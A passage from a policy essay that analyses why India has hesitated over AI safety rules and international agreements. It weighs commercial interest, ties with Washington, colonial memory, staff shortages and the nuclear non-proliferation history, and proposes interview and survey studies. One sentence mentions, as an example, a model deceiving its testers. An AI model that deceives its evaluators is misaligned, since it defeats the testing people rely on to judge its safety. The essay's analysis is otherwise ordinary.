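Commercial interest in cheap AI and quick investment best explains India's caution about domestic rules. PIB, the government's press office, presents the subsidised GPUs as part of the "democratisation" of AI. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the government courts American technology companies while promoting home-grown products, and they cite recent investment announcements by Microsoft ($17.5 billion) and Amazon ($35 billion). The Guidelines advised Indian regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. The NPT can't explain that advice, because an Indian licence for Indian AI would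 not help any nuclear power keep its lead.

India's ties with Washington could explain the timing of its shift on AI safety. India signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts when the Biden administration supported talks on AI safety, and it left safety out of the Delhi declaration when the Trump administration was hostile to them. In June 2026 Krishnan asked the United States for reliable, long-term access to frontier models, with no abrupt cutoffs, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). Officials who need that assurance will hesitate to endorse a slowdown that the White House opposes. They may also dislike a slowdown whatever the White House's position, because it would require the United States and China to agree, and Xavier thinks a bargain between those two would be Delhi's "worst nightmare". But India doesn't simply follow Washington, since it endorsed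 the Paris summit statement although the United States refused to.

More Indians share a memory of colonial rule than of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that memory also explains why founders with no background in diplomacy express views so similar to those of retired ambassadors. In AI diplomacy, India has acted more as it did in the climate talks than as it did over the NPT. It never joined the NPT, but it signed the climate agreements and bargained for money and lighter obligations. It has taken part in every AI summit since Bletchley, hosted one, and asked for computing power and access. Xavier, however, calls India's stance on climate mostly defensive and its approach to technology proactive.

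The government's shortage of technical staff explains neglect better than it explains suspicion. The Guidelines committee admitted that officials and regulators often lack the technical grounding to manage AI risks. An official who can't judge whether a model is deceiving its testers will probably set the question aside and deal with deepfakes, which are easier to understand. In 2026 the first agencies to act were CERT-In and the Reserve Bank, which already had staff who understood cyberattacks.

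### Why the causes are hard to separate

These causes have influenced one another for fifty years. Export controls helped keep India behind in computing, which left it dependent on American chips. That dependence made good relations with Washington more valuable. Colonial history also affected how Indians understood the NPT, as the word "apartheid" suggests. Krishnan's request for assurances could come from the memory of Tarapur, from commercial dependence or from ordinary prudence, and his words are consistent with all three.

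Changes over time are more informative. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the government went from seeing no need for an AI law to saying, as Hindustan Times reported, that the risks had crossed a "threshold". The history of the NPT can't explain that change, because it stayed the same throughout, although it might explain why India was sceptical at first. The next change of administration in Washington will allow another comparison. If an American president supports AI safety rules again and India soon does too, ties with Washington will look more important than any grievance.

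Cabinet papers would be the most useful evidence, but India seldom releases them. Researchers could instead interview officials, asking why they hold their views before mentioning nuclear weapons, and record their ages. Diplomats who joined the service after the 2008 waiver have worked only in a period when India could buy most technology. If the nuclear experience matters, they should be less suspicious than older colleagues in similar jobs.

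An experiment like Campbell and Kay's would test the explanation more directly. All participants would read the same evidence about AI risk. Half would then read about an agreement that exempts the laboratories already at the frontier, and half about one that binds every laboratory equally, as the Chemical Weapons Convention binds every member. Both groups would say whether they thought an AI catastrophe was likely and whether India should sign. If people who read the unequal version were less likely to expect a catastrophe, distrust of the remedy would be affecting their view of the danger. If they were only less willing to sign, the narrower claim about remedies would be right.

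Fewer than 200 respondents would be enough to distinguish 50 per cent from 70 per cent four times out of five, and Delhi's ministries and think tanks could supply that many. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment in a country like Kenya, because people anywhere may dislike an unfair agreement. The results would suggest that India's nuclear history contributed to the effect only if the effect were clearly larger in India.
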